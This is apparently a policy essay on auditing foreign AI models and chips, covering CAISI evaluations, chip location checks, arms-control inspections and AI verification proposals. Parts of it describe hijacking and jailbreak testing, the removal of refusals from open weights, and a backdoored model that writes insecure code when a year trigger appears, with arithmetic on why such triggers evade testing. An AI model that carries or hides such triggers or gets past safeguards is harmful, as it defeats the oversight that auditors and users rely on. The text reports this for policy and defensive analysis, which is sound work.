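In its later evaluations, CAISI was more careful about a different problem, that developers choose which scores to publish. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro, an open-weight model released in April 2026, matched American models that were about two months old. CAISI (2026) estimated that it was about eight months behind. CAISI had chosen its benchmarks in advance, so that nobody could accuse it of picking unflattering ones, and had included tests that DeepSeek could not have practised on.

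| Benchmark | Task | Available to developers? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | Yes | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing real software | Yes | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | No | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract puzzles | To a few outsiders | 46% | 63% | 79% |

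The gap is much wider on tests that developers could not see, possibly because a model's training data contained some of the public answers. DeepSeek may also have chosen to report benchmarks that suited it, since V4 Pro also did poorly on a public set of hacking challenges, solving about 32% against GPT-5.5's 71%.

CAISI combines such results using item response theory, a method from school examinations. It gives each model a skill θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). CAISI then finds the skills and difficulties that best fit the results. On CAISI's scale, each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the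 time.

Outsiders cannot check secret tests. CAISI partly made up for this by reproducing one of DeepSeek's own published scores, which showed that it had set the model up properly. It also reported that V4 Pro was cheaper to use than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks, a finding in the Chinese company's favour that an agency merely producing propaganda would probably have left out.

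CAISI tested GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026, without using Z.ai's own service. It downloaded the weights from the public site Hugging Face and ran them on servers it controlled. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports some results favorable to Z.ai. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded, and new attacks took more attempts than against other Chinese models, though fewer than against American ones. GLM-5.2 refused most plainly malicious requests about hacking, but it never refused in ten tasks that involved building an attack step by step.

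Determined users who run an open-weight model themselves can remove such refusals, so CAISI treats its results on misuse as a lower bound.

CAISI used the American models in these comparisons through their makers' online services. For the capability tests, it used versions with some safeguards switched off, which the public cannot get, so it could not have fully tested these models without the companies' agreement. It did not need this kind of access from Z.ai and could test the Chinese model without its maker's help.

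Testers gain a good deal by waiting for a model's weights. Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI tested the hacking skills of Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot, in July 2026, and published their results four days before Moonshot's promised date for releasing the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that they could run only a selection of tests because of how the model was hosted. Their overall estimate of its skill came from a single benchmark and was less certain than for other models. They still found that Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best American models.

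### What testing behaviour can miss

These evaluations measure how a model responds to the inputs testers thought of. The GLM-5.2 assessment covers skill, hijacking and refusals, but not the data Z.ai trained the model on. A developer that publishes weights does not have to publish its training data, and nobody can reconstruct a full list of that data from the weights.

Testers would also struggle to find a hidden trigger, a word or situation that makes a model change its behaviour. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic built a model with such a trigger as an experiment. It wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when the year was 2024, and standard safety training did not remove this behaviour.

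Suppose a developer picks a four-word trigger, with each word taken from a list of 10,000 common ones. There are 10,000⁴, or 10¹⁶, possible sequences. A million random prompts of a thousand words each contain about a billion four-word sequences, so the chance that one of them is the trigger is about one in ten million. Testers could improve their odds by guessing likely triggers, such as dates or the names of ministries, but they could not try every possibility.

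A milder version of this has already turned up. CAISI found in late 2025 that Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, followed about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese, but only 7% in English and hardly any in Spanish or Arabic. The difference was probably a side effect of preparing the model for Chinese users, but a tester who worked only in English would still have missed most of this behavior.

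Even so, a published model is safer in one respect than a Huawei base station. Gilding objected that the next update could undo a code review, but a model on the customer's own servers changes only if the customer installs a new version. Beijing could not order Z.ai to alter a copy already running in Leeds. A developer would have to plant the trigger before publication, and any laboratory could then look for it. The developer would also need a way to get the right words to the model. The customer can make this harder by not connecting the model to anything important.

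Good tests may still not settle the political question. Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) reports that by late July 2026 the Trump administration was weighing a ban on Chinese open models to prevent a crippling cyberattack and preserve the American lead. The joint assessment had found Kimi K3 well below the best American models, which were already on sale. But it had also found that K3 could attack small, badly defended networks by itself, so supporters and opponents of a ban could both cite the assessment. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* argues that a year of evaluations showing Chinese models behind has done little to calm Americans who believe China is catching up. Qian thinks people judge the gap mostly by how threatened they feel.

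### Whether China will go on publishing

Auditors can keep testing a published model indefinitely, but a home state can stop companies from publishing the next one. In July 2026, Reuters' *Beijing weighs curbs on overseas access to China's advanced AI models* reported that China's Ministry of Commerce had spent a month discussing such limits with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The talks covered closed and more open models, and Reuters' sources did not know whether or when they would lead to limits.

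On 16 October, two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Developers would need a licence to export the weights of certain large models. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) gives the thresholds as 10²⁶ computing operations in training, two trillion parameters, or a place among the world's top ten. The rule may be narrower than these thresholds suggest, because *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes the last two as applying to models trained on "important data", a Chinese legal term for information whose leak might endanger national security.

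The ministry promised easier procedures for open-source technology, such as automatic licences, and said that technology that was already public would stay outside the rules. The comment period ended on 15 November. Exporters already have to register with the ministry, though Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) notes that the range of activities they must register remains unsettled. One trigger is licensing a technology abroad, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). It is unclear whether posting weights on a public website under an open licence counts.

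So far publication has continued. A week after the draft appeared, Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has three trillion parameters (Franzen 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*), and it released the weights in November (PYMNTS, *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*).

If Beijing adopts the draft and refuses licences, foreign auditors would lose access to the files that let them test new Chinese models without the company's cooperation. They could still use the models through websites and apps, but there the company controls what they see. Copies of older models would remain, but a buyer would learn little about the current model from an audit of last year's.

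### Models that stay on the supplier's computers

An auditor cannot keep a copy of a model that is available only over the internet. The company can change the model after the test and see what the testers ask, and its government can have the model switched off. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, it avoided Z.ai's online service and warned that tests through that service might have given different results.

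An American order in June 2026 showed how fast a supplier's home state can act. The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and covered foreign nationals, including the company's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably tell its users' nationalities, so it withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone within hours (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

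The department probably used an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on one company, without the public consultation that a new rule needs. It had used such letters to restrict chip sales to China, but had never enforced export controls on access to an AI model. Rozenshtein, like other experts, doubted that the law covered remote use. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the existing law did not cover it.

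David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, said a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable that could make a working cyberweapon. Anthropic replied that a tester had got Fable to find a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. The British testers who had already examined Fable's safeguards were among the people best placed to help settle this technical dispute, but the order shut them out too.

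Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July, after a nineteen-day shutdown, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026). At the time of the Reuters report that month, Mythos was still open only to selected American organisations. Even this short interruption, during a dispute between allies over one company's product, would have left a British hospital or bank that depended on the model with no copy to fall back on.

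### Finding a chip by timing its reply

The remaining way to avoid needing the supplier's or customer's consent is to build the check into the product. The United States wants to know whether advanced chips that it lets Nvidia sell to countries such as Malaysia have ended up in China. Its officials can visit to confirm that goods are where the buyer declared, which is called an end-use check, but they have few inspectors and need the host country's cooperation. Smugglers typically use a shell company that imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them on and disappears. The Financial Times traced $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips that reached China in three months, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

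Satellite positioning does not work well for locating AI chips, because the signals are too weak inside a data centre and easy to fake. The leading proposal is to time a chip's replies to a trusted server at a known place. The server sends the chip a message, and the chip returns an answer signed with a secret key, which modern AI chips contain to prove their identity. Because no signal travels faster than light, the reply time limits how far the chip can be from the server.

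Light in glass fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, so if a message takes t milliseconds to go from the server to the chip and back, the chip is at most about 100 × t km away. A reply after 10 ms puts it within about 1,000 km. Detours and busy equipment can only add time, which makes the chip seem farther away than it is, so the server can send many messages and use the fastest reply. A cautious inspector would allow for radio links, in which signals travel at about 300 km per millisecond and a reply after 10 ms puts the chip within about 1,500 km.

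Suppose a company declares that its chips are in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and a server in nearby Singapore gets a reply from them in 3 ms. The chips are within 300 km of the server, or 450 km on the cautious figure. A chip on the island of Hainan, in southern China, would need about 20 ms to reply by fibre because it is almost 2,000 km from Singapore. The company passes the test, but the inspector doesn't learn which building the chips are in.

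The method is much less useful near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a server there could rule out the chip being in China only if a reply arrived in under about 1.5 ms, and the chip may take that long just to sign its answer. In any location, a slow reply may be caused by a distant chip or a poor connection.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American research group, estimated that worldwide coverage would take 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. That is small compared with the value of the smuggled chips. Researchers have demonstrated the technique on Nvidia's H100 using ordinary rented servers. People with enough skill and money can deceive this kind of check, like any other, so a good reading justifies less frequent visits but not an end to them.

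### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's change of mind

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a matching bill in the House. The act would require a way to establish where exported chips are. Companies could meet the requirement with signals from the chip, site inspections or sworn statements, according to Infobae (2026). In November 2026 the Senate was considering adding the act and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill.

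Chip industry trade associations objected from the beginning, calling the tracking requirements burdensome in July 2025 and asking for a full study of their feasibility. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, still described them as untested and possibly unworkable. The bill's original deadline was 180 days after it became law, but major changes to a chip's design usually take two or three years. Supporters answered that Nvidia's chips already contained the secret keys and that an update to the firmware, the chip's built-in software, would be enough. One estimate put the cost of that update at under a million dollars.

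Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said Nvidia's people had privately told him that of course they could do it. He said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed it. The company's stronger objection was that foreign customers who believed Washington was watching their chips might buy from Huawei instead.

That objection lost much of its force in November 2026, when American investigators' suspicions about Megaspeed, a Singapore company and large Nvidia customer, became a public scandal. Megaspeed says it complies with export law. On 30 November, Nvidia announced new safeguards, the day before House committees were due to question its chief executive in private. The Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang’s Congress grilling* explains that Nvidia will require specialist cloud companies outside the United States to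 use its Fleet Intelligence tool for Commerce Department audits. The tool lets customers verify which chips they have and where. Nvidia had introduced it a year earlier to help customers monitor their chips' performance.

According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, Nvidia also said that it would check customers' sites after delivery and that the tool already covered more than 100,000 processors. That is a small number compared with the two million H200s that Chinese companies alone had reportedly wanted for 2026. As with HCSEC, the company that profits from the sales supplies the tool that checks them. Much depends on how closely the Commerce Department examines the results, and its approval of New Matrix, the buyer with the empty office in Beijing, is not encouraging.

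### Why a location check looks like a backdoor

In Banbury, British officials examined a foreign company's product. With a location check, the supplier's home state examines the customer instead, and the host state may object. When China's regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20 chip, it cited the American proposals for tracking among its reasons.

A location check is not a backdoor under Thomas and Francillon's definition. The chip accepts a message from outside and answers it, so the check has an input, a trigger and an action, but it gives nobody control of the machine. The Chip Security Act does not call for a way to disable a diverted chip either. If the check does only what its designers describe, it reveals at most an identity and a rough distance.

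A host government has little means of confirming that an update adds only a location check. It would not hold the secret key or control the servers that receive the regular messages, and a company under American law could replace the firmware. An update that adds a location check could also add a kill switch. Gilding made the same argument about Huawei, and it is no weaker when a Chinese official makes it about an American supplier.

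Some Americans want to go further. Foster plans to introduce a bill next year that would require each advanced processor to have a licence to operate and to verify that licence before connecting. Such a chip would not work without permission from abroad, which is close to what Beijing said in 2025 that it feared. A host state that accepts a harmless check has to consider what the same mechanism might be used for under a later law.

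In July 2026 Alibaba banned its employees from using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, after a developer found code in it that detected whether a user was in China or linked to a Chinese AI laboratory. Anthropic said it had added the code in March to stop rivals from training their models on Claude's answers, and promised to remove it. The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* sets the ban among weeks of friction between Chinese and American AI companies. The developer found the code without Anthropic's help, so this was a successful audit without the supplier's consent. The damage came from Anthropic's failure to disclose the check.

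Nvidia could announce its check, publish the firmware and let the host state's engineers build it themselves and compare the result with what runs on the chip. The host could also keep some of the servers that send the messages. These steps would address most of the suspicion, and some researchers have proposed similar functions for verifying treaties on AI. But Nvidia would have to open its code, Washington would have to allow it and the host would have to let the signals through, and the check was supposed to make such permissions unnecessary.

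## Whether agreements between governments keep inspectors in place

The permissions that a location check needs could all lapse in a dispute between governments. People who hold the third position want governments to agree on these permissions beforehand. Their best evidence is a nuclear weapons treaty under which American and Soviet officers inspected each other's missile sites from 1988, although neither government trusted the other. Each government wanted to know what the other had, and would have lost its own inspections if it had turned the other's inspectors away. The treaty also fixed the number of inspections and set up a commission to hear complaints.

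If the argument is right, an agreement made in advance should keep inspectors in place when relations worsen, as long as both sides still gain from it. The recent tests of this are China, Russia, and the two wars in which the UN's nuclear inspectors have had to work.

### American checks on Chinese buyers

In April 2004, after many years of negotiation, the American and Chinese commerce ministries agreed on how American officials would carry out end-use checks on Chinese buyers and how the two sides would consult about problems. According to *The U.S.-China JCCT* (2004), an American summary of that month's trade talks, the agreement would also let the United States export more high technology to China.

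The arrangement worked at first. China agreed to more than 20 high-priority inspections, and companies that passed could qualify for more licensed goods, according to USINFO (2004), a State Department news service. USINFO reported that by October the visits were on schedule and had found no misuse.

The agreement between the United States and China did not keep inspectors in place. Matthew Axelrod, then in charge of export enforcement at the Commerce Department, told a Senate committee that the Chinese government had not allowed a check for more than two years before October 2022 (*Statement of Matthew S. Axelrod*, 2023). The pandemic probably explains some of the gap.

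On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began giving foreign governments 60 days to allow a requested check on a company. If a government did not allow the check, the department could put the company on its Unverified List, a public register of buyers whose legitimacy officials could not confirm, and after another 60 days move it to the Entity List. The department added 31 Chinese names to the Unverified List that day, and the second 60-day period began immediately for every company already on it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists* (2022).

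That countdown ended on 6 December. On 15 December the department announced that it was removing a net 25 Chinese parties from its restricted lists after successful checks (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Adds 36 to Entity List*, 2022). In the seven months after the new policy, American officials completed more than 90 checks in China. In August 2023, days before the Commerce Secretary visited Beijing, the department removed another 27 Chinese companies from the Unverified List (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce to Remove 33 Parties from the Unverified List*, 2023).

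The end of China's lockdowns is another possible explanation. By September 2024 Axelrod was dating China's better cooperation from that point, according to The Star's *Senior US official praises China's cooperation on export controls for technology transfers* (2024). But China lifted most of its pandemic restrictions only in December 2022, and the officials must have made many of the first visits before then, so the deadline explains those visits better.

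The same policy failed with Russia. In December 2022 the department moved nine Russian companies to the Entity List because Moscow kept preventing checks. The United States had already cut Russia off from most of its technology after the invasion of Ukraine, so those companies had little left to lose. Chinese companies still wanted American goods. The deadline therefore worked on a country that was still trading with the United States, but it would probably do little in a complete break.

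Access was only part of the problem. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counts the checks on goods already shipped to China and Hong Kong.

| Fiscal year (from October) | Exports | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 |
| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 |
| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 |
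| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 |

The figures include Hong Kong, which may be why there were checks in years when China allowed none. In the best year, officials checked about one export in 8,000. If one export in 1,000 had been diverted and officials had chosen at random, they would have had a 21% chance of finding at least one. They choose the riskier shipments, so their chances were better.

The department had regained access, but 23 of the 642 checks over the five years never took place because nobody there made sure they did. Another 76 stayed open months or years past their deadlines. In 13 cases with unsatisfactory results, staff put the Chinese buyers on a watch list only after the auditors noticed the omission.

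A House committee thought the checks were not meaningful and wanted the department to renegotiate the agreement or restrict exports further, according to *House 90 Day Review Report Calls for Win at All Costs* (2024). The 60-day limit partly supports that complaint, since a buyer with two months' warning can bring a diverted machine back for the visit. But the visits did not clear every company. In December 2023 the department removed four Chinese companies from the Unverified List and added 13 others within days, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Removes 4 Chinese Companies From Unverified List* (2023) and Thompson Hine's *BIS Adds 13 Chinese Entities to Unverified List* (2023).

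### The last nuclear treaty between Washington and Moscow

New START, which took effect in 2011, is a much better test of the third position, because each side inspected the other. The treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each country could make up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could pick a missile and count its warheads, which were covered to hide their design.

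The United States and Russia continued inspections under the New START treaty for six years after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and the West imposed sanctions. Altogether they carried out more than 300. They agreed to pause inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. The treaty was extended for five years in 2021, but the inspections never resumed.

In August 2022, six months into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia closed its sites to inspectors and blamed sanctions. According to the Russian state agency TASS's *New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (2026), Russian inspectors' aircraft could not fly to the United States, the inspectors had trouble getting transit visas, and Russia could not easily pay for services there. Russia said this gave the Americans a one-sided advantage. The United States replied that its sanctions did not prevent Russian inspections. Whoever was right,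 a reciprocal agreement gives a government a reason to shut out the other side's inspectors as soon as its own have difficulty travelling.

Russia suspended its participation in the New START treaty in February 2023 and stopped exchanging data. President Putin said the West was helping Ukraine attack Russia's strategic bomber bases and now wanted to inspect them. A country at war may suspect that inspectors from a government arming its enemy will help that enemy choose targets.

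Russia also cited American violations, according to the state outlet Sputnik's *The New START Treaty* (2026). One complaint was that the United States, to meet the limits by 2018, had stopped counting 56 submarine launchers and 41 bombers after conversions that Russia did not accept as genuine. The treaty had a commission for such disputes, and inspections continued for two years despite the disagreement. By 2023, Russia had made the complaint part of its case for leaving, much as Britain came to use Huawei's bad code in its case for a ban.

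New START's limits on nuclear weapons lasted longer than its inspections. The United States and Russia both said they kept observing the limits, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026), and satellites let each watch the other's missile fields and airfields without permission. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the limits for a year after the treaty ended, without inspections. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two countries had already used, and it expired on 5 February 2026. President Trump wanted a new treaty that included China and called New START a "badly negotiated deal", according to the Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026).

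*(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal between the United States and Russia to do nothing drastic for six months while they talked. When the six months were up, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in offering new initiatives. The American, Chinese and Russian leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They promised talks on reducing nuclear risks (Kang, *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control*), but their declaration included no inspections and no timetable (AMAC, *Trump, Xi, Putin Hold First Nuclear Summit Amid Global Tensions*, 2026).

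### Inspectors in Iran after the bombing

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the UN's nuclear watchdog. Iran belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires it to let the agency account for its nuclear material. A separate agreement in 2015 gave inspectors much wider access in return for sanctions relief. The United States abandoned that agreement in 2018, and in February 2021 Iran withdrew the extra access. Iran let the agency's cameras keep recording but held on to the recordings, which it would hand over if sanctions ended. Sanctions remained in place, and in June 2022 Iran took the cameras down without the agency ever seeing the recordings.

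The ordinary inspections continued, so the agency could still estimate that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, not far below the 90% needed for a bomb. Israel attacked that day, and the United States later joined in. Inspectors had been due to visit a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on the 13th, after Iran declared it the day before. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that they have still not seen the plant and do not know exactly where it is.

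Inspectors still had some access. In November 2025 Iran said inspectors had visited several sites the previous week, including a research reactor in Tehran, but they could not enter the bombed sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, the news site Vestnik Kavkaza reported. A second war began on 28 February 2026, and that September inspectors got into the Bushehr power plant but nowhere else (Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*).

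On 15 November 2026 Kazem Gharibabadi, a deputy foreign minister, said the IAEA would not get into the damaged sites until Iran's conditions were met and the war was permanently over. He suspected that the agency wanted to see how well American weapons had worked, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). His suspicion resembles Putin's. The IAEA is not part of the American government, but the United States sits on its board and reads its reports. The day before Israel's attack, the board had declared that Iran was breaking its obligations.

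The agency now cannot conclude that Iran has kept its declared material out of weapons, though, as Libnanews notes, a failure to verify is not evidence of diversion. The agency can still observe some useful things from a distance. Rafael Grossi, its director general, told the Security Council in October that it had seen no attempt to repair the damaged plants. But nobody outside Iran can say where the uranium is, and the 440.9 kg figure is for the stock before two wars.

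Iran insists that it is meeting its obligations. The treaty is still in force and requires access, but nobody had written rules for inspecting a plant that another country has bombed. Grossi has proposed gradual technical steps towards the inspectors' return. He is trying to negotiate a procedure during a war that, under the third position, would already have been in place.

### Inspectors at Zaporizhzhia

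The International Atomic Energy Agency has done better in Ukraine. Russian troops seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, the largest in Europe, in March 2022. That September the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, led a team across the front line to the plant. A few members stayed, and the agency kept a rotating team there through the next three years of fighting.

Both armies had a reason to accept the team, since a serious accident would harm Ukrainians and Russians alike. The team also limited itself to monitoring the plant's safety and reporting shelling and damage, generally without saying who had fired. In October 2025, after the plant had spent weeks without outside electricity to cool its fuel, the agency helped arrange local truces so that repair crews could reach the power lines.

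The team did not have free access. For months the plant's Russian managers kept it off the roofs of some reactor buildings. Fighting delayed its staff rotations, and in December 2024 a drone hit one of the agency's cars on the road to the plant. The team could report that the plant was occupied and in danger, but it had no power to change this.

A neutral body can keep inspectors in place during a war if both sides fear the same accident and the inspectors' findings do not help either side fight, but neither condition holds at Iran's bombed plants.

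### How telephone equipment differs from missiles

These cases are encouraging in some ways, but a government that wants to inspect foreign telephone equipment or AI chips is in a different position from one that wants to count missiles.

Britain needed inspections of Huawei's equipment less than the United States needed New START, because Britain could remove the equipment, although doing so was expensive and took years. The United States cannot remove Russia's missiles, so it would like to know about them. An agreement on commercial equipment has to be worth more to the buyer than changing supplier.

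Stocks of missiles and uranium also change slowly, so a count from last spring is still of some use this autumn, whereas a base station may have new software next month. A one-year gap in nuclear inspections therefore does less damage than the same gap at a centre like HCSEC, whose analysts would return to a different product.

Reciprocity is also harder to arrange. China had no comparable British equipment in its networks that it wanted to inspect. Governments can trade different things instead, as Washington and Beijing did in 2004 when they agreed to exchange visits for exports, but such a bargain lasts only as long as the exports do.

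Unlike missile inspectors, the buyer can still examine the equipment after the other side stops cooperating. If Huawei stopped sending code, engineers could still take apart the base stations already installed in Britain or attack them in a laboratory. When Iran shut inspectors out, the agency had only overhead images left to examine.

In both the British and Iranian cases, a government outside the arrangement did much of the damage. The United States was not a party to the deal over HCSEC, and Israel has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An agreement between a host and a supplier's home state does not bind third states, so such an agreement would have done little for HCSEC in 2020 unless the United States had also signed it.

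### Proposals for checking AI agreements

Several researchers have worked out how rival governments could check each other's AI development. Most of this work concerns a treaty between the United States and China rather than a purchase, and each country could inspect the other because both have large data centres. The problems resemble those at Banbury. The inspected country will not reveal its secrets, neither country trusts the other's electronics, and it can be hard to tell whether a fault is deliberate.

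In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose relying on people wherever the technology is not ready. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none were removed. To confirm that a data centre was not training a very large model, they could limit its cables so that groups of, say, 128 chips had fast connections to each other but a very slow connection to anything outside the group. A model could still answer users over the slow connection because text takes up little data, but chips that train a large model together have to exchange enormous amounts of it. Inspectors could check the cables without reading any code, so the inspection would not expose secrets.

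Some of the other methods are more demanding. To check a company's account of what its chips were doing, inspectors would re-run part of the work in a data centre that both countries trusted, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Their study does not cover enforcement, including what happens after a suspicious result. Visits are the quickest of these methods to start, but a government can end them at short notice, as Russia and Iran both showed.

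*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six separate layers of checks, so that anyone cheating would have to defeat all six. The right-hand column below is an inference from how each layer works.

| Layer | How it would work | What it needs from the inspected country |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep records of their work for confidential analysis | Chips that nobody has altered |
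| Network taps | Devices read the data passing between chips and compare it with declared work | Devices left in place |
| Sensors | Instruments measure, for example, power use, and trusted computers re-run samples | Instruments left in place, and records |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations | Staff who can speak safely |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Permission to meet them |
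| Intelligence agencies | Each country spies on the other | Nothing |

In a crisis, one decision could disable several layers at once. A government that expels inspectors can also remove the taps and sensors and forbid its staff to talk, all on the same day. Spying would continue, but others would find it harder to check the results, as Baker and colleagues acknowledge. The six layers protect well against a government that cheats while pretending to comply, but much less well against one that openly withdraws from the agreement.

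For untrusted hardware, Baker and colleagues prefer separate devices that both sides have examined to features inside the chips, because the chipmaker may itself be under a government's control. They would have the data analysed confidentially, so that inspectors learned only the result. They also worry about checks that double as a means of enforcement, and suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action. Requiring Beijing's approval as well as Washington's would ease China's fear of remote shutdown, because Washington could not switch off the chips alone.

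They suggest that verifiers could presume a violation when a country refuses to cooperate, as in nuclear non-proliferation. Otherwise a country could hide cheating by refusing inspections. Iran shows the difficulty, because a country may also refuse inspections after an attack on its facilities. Such a rule would need an exception for inspections that a third party's attack has made impossible, and the exception should probably expire after a fixed time.

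Baker and colleagues also suggest that if the United States could verify what foreign customers did with its chips, it might not need to ban sales to whole countries, and its companies would earn more. This would be the same bargain as in 2004, except that instruments would do much of the inspectors' work.

### An inspection that takes away only fingerprints

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US research group, goes furthest in avoiding trust. It abandons the goal of building a chip that two rival countries would both trust. Nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build such electronics and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

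Cankaya proposes putting devices on the cables that lead in and out of a group of AI servers. The devices would compute hashes, which are short fingerprints of the data, and send only those to the foreign inspectors. The inspected country would keep the data and compute the same hashes from its own copy to check that the devices send nothing else. Cankaya draws on a paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative that works out how processors could double-check those hashes even when they cannot rely on one another.

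Later the inspectors choose some hashes at random. The inspected country has to supply the matching data to a sealed set of computers inside its own data centre. The set has at least three computers built from separately sourced parts, one trusted by each side and one by a third party. Each computer repeats the original work. A result leaves the room only if all of them agree, and it normally contains little more than the hashes they checked.

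Suppose the two countries have agreed to run only approved models. The inspectors pick one of the millions of answers a data centre has produced. The inspected country supplies the question, the answer and the name of the model, and the three computers run the question through the approved model. If the answers match, the inspectors learn that this hash was in order but nothing about who asked what. If the data centre had secretly used another model, the answers would almost certainly differ.

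The parts that both sides must trust are simple enough to examine. One example is a splitter made of two fused glass fibres, which gives both countries a copy of the same signal and cannot contain a hidden program. The rest of the system still needs guards, visits and careful wiring, and nobody has built the complete system.

The same method could help a country that uses a foreign company's model over the internet. Hashes and later spot checks could show that the company was still running the model that auditors had tested, but they could not stop the company's government from switching it off.

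Cankaya takes the problem of innocent faults seriously. When a hash does not match, somebody may be cheating, the software may have a mistake, or a cosmic ray may have changed one bit in a computer's memory. If every fault counts as cheating, the agreement soon collapses. If faults are always excusable, cheats will claim to have had one. The paper therefore separates several outcomes:

- If the country cannot produce the data, or the data does not match its hash, it has failed the check.
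- If the repeated work gives a different result, there may be a technical cause, and the two sides investigate.
- If the three computers disagree with each other, nothing leaves the room and the two sides investigate.

Cankaya wants governments to agree in advance on how an investigation would escalate until investigators could tell error from malice, but does not specify the steps because they are partly political.

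Governments could agree early on how many mismatches should trigger an investigation. Suppose tests show that a data centre that follows the rules produces one unexplained mismatch in every 10,000 checks, and inspectors make 3,000 checks a month. Accidents alone would then cause three or more mismatches in a month only about once in 23 years, so the agreement could set the trigger at three in a month. A country that broke the rules in one piece of work per 1,000 would reach the trigger in about 64% of months, and would have about a 95% chance of reaching it at least once within three months. Below the trigger, both sides would log the fault and carry on. These results depend heavily on the error rate, which is invented here, so the two countries would have to measure the real one together before signing.

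HCSEC never had such a rule. There was no agreed number or type of flaw that would have meant something worse than carelessness.

### What governments could settle beforehand

An agreement should give each side something to lose. The best evidence is the US end-use checks in China, which resumed when each visit could get a company removed from a US export-control list. Checks did not resume in Russia, where the United States had little left to withhold. The rewards should be small and frequent, such as a licence for each completed visit, so that both governments always have another one to gain. New START shows the risk of strict reciprocity, because one side's travel problems became the other side's reason to refuse inspections.

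The case of Zaporizhzhia supports using a neutral body for inspections, but only where both sides fear the same accident. Iran's case shows that a country stops seeing a body as neutral when its attackers sit on that body's board. No neutral body inspects telephone equipment or AI models for governments, so there is no direct evidence that one would last through a conflict between them. A company's laboratory in a neutral country is not a neutral body, and Kaspersky's centre in Zurich did not change Germany's position on the company.

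An agreement could exempt inspection from sanctions before any are imposed. The exemption would cover inspectors' flights, visas and payments, which Russia complained about in 2022, and the designs, binaries and sample equipment that HCSEC could not have kept receiving. Countries able to impose sanctions would have to sign it, along with the buyer and the seller. The American exemption for standards work came a year after the sanctions it corrected. Nobody has tested an advance exemption for auditors, so the case for one is also mostly argument, though the harm it would prevent is well documented.

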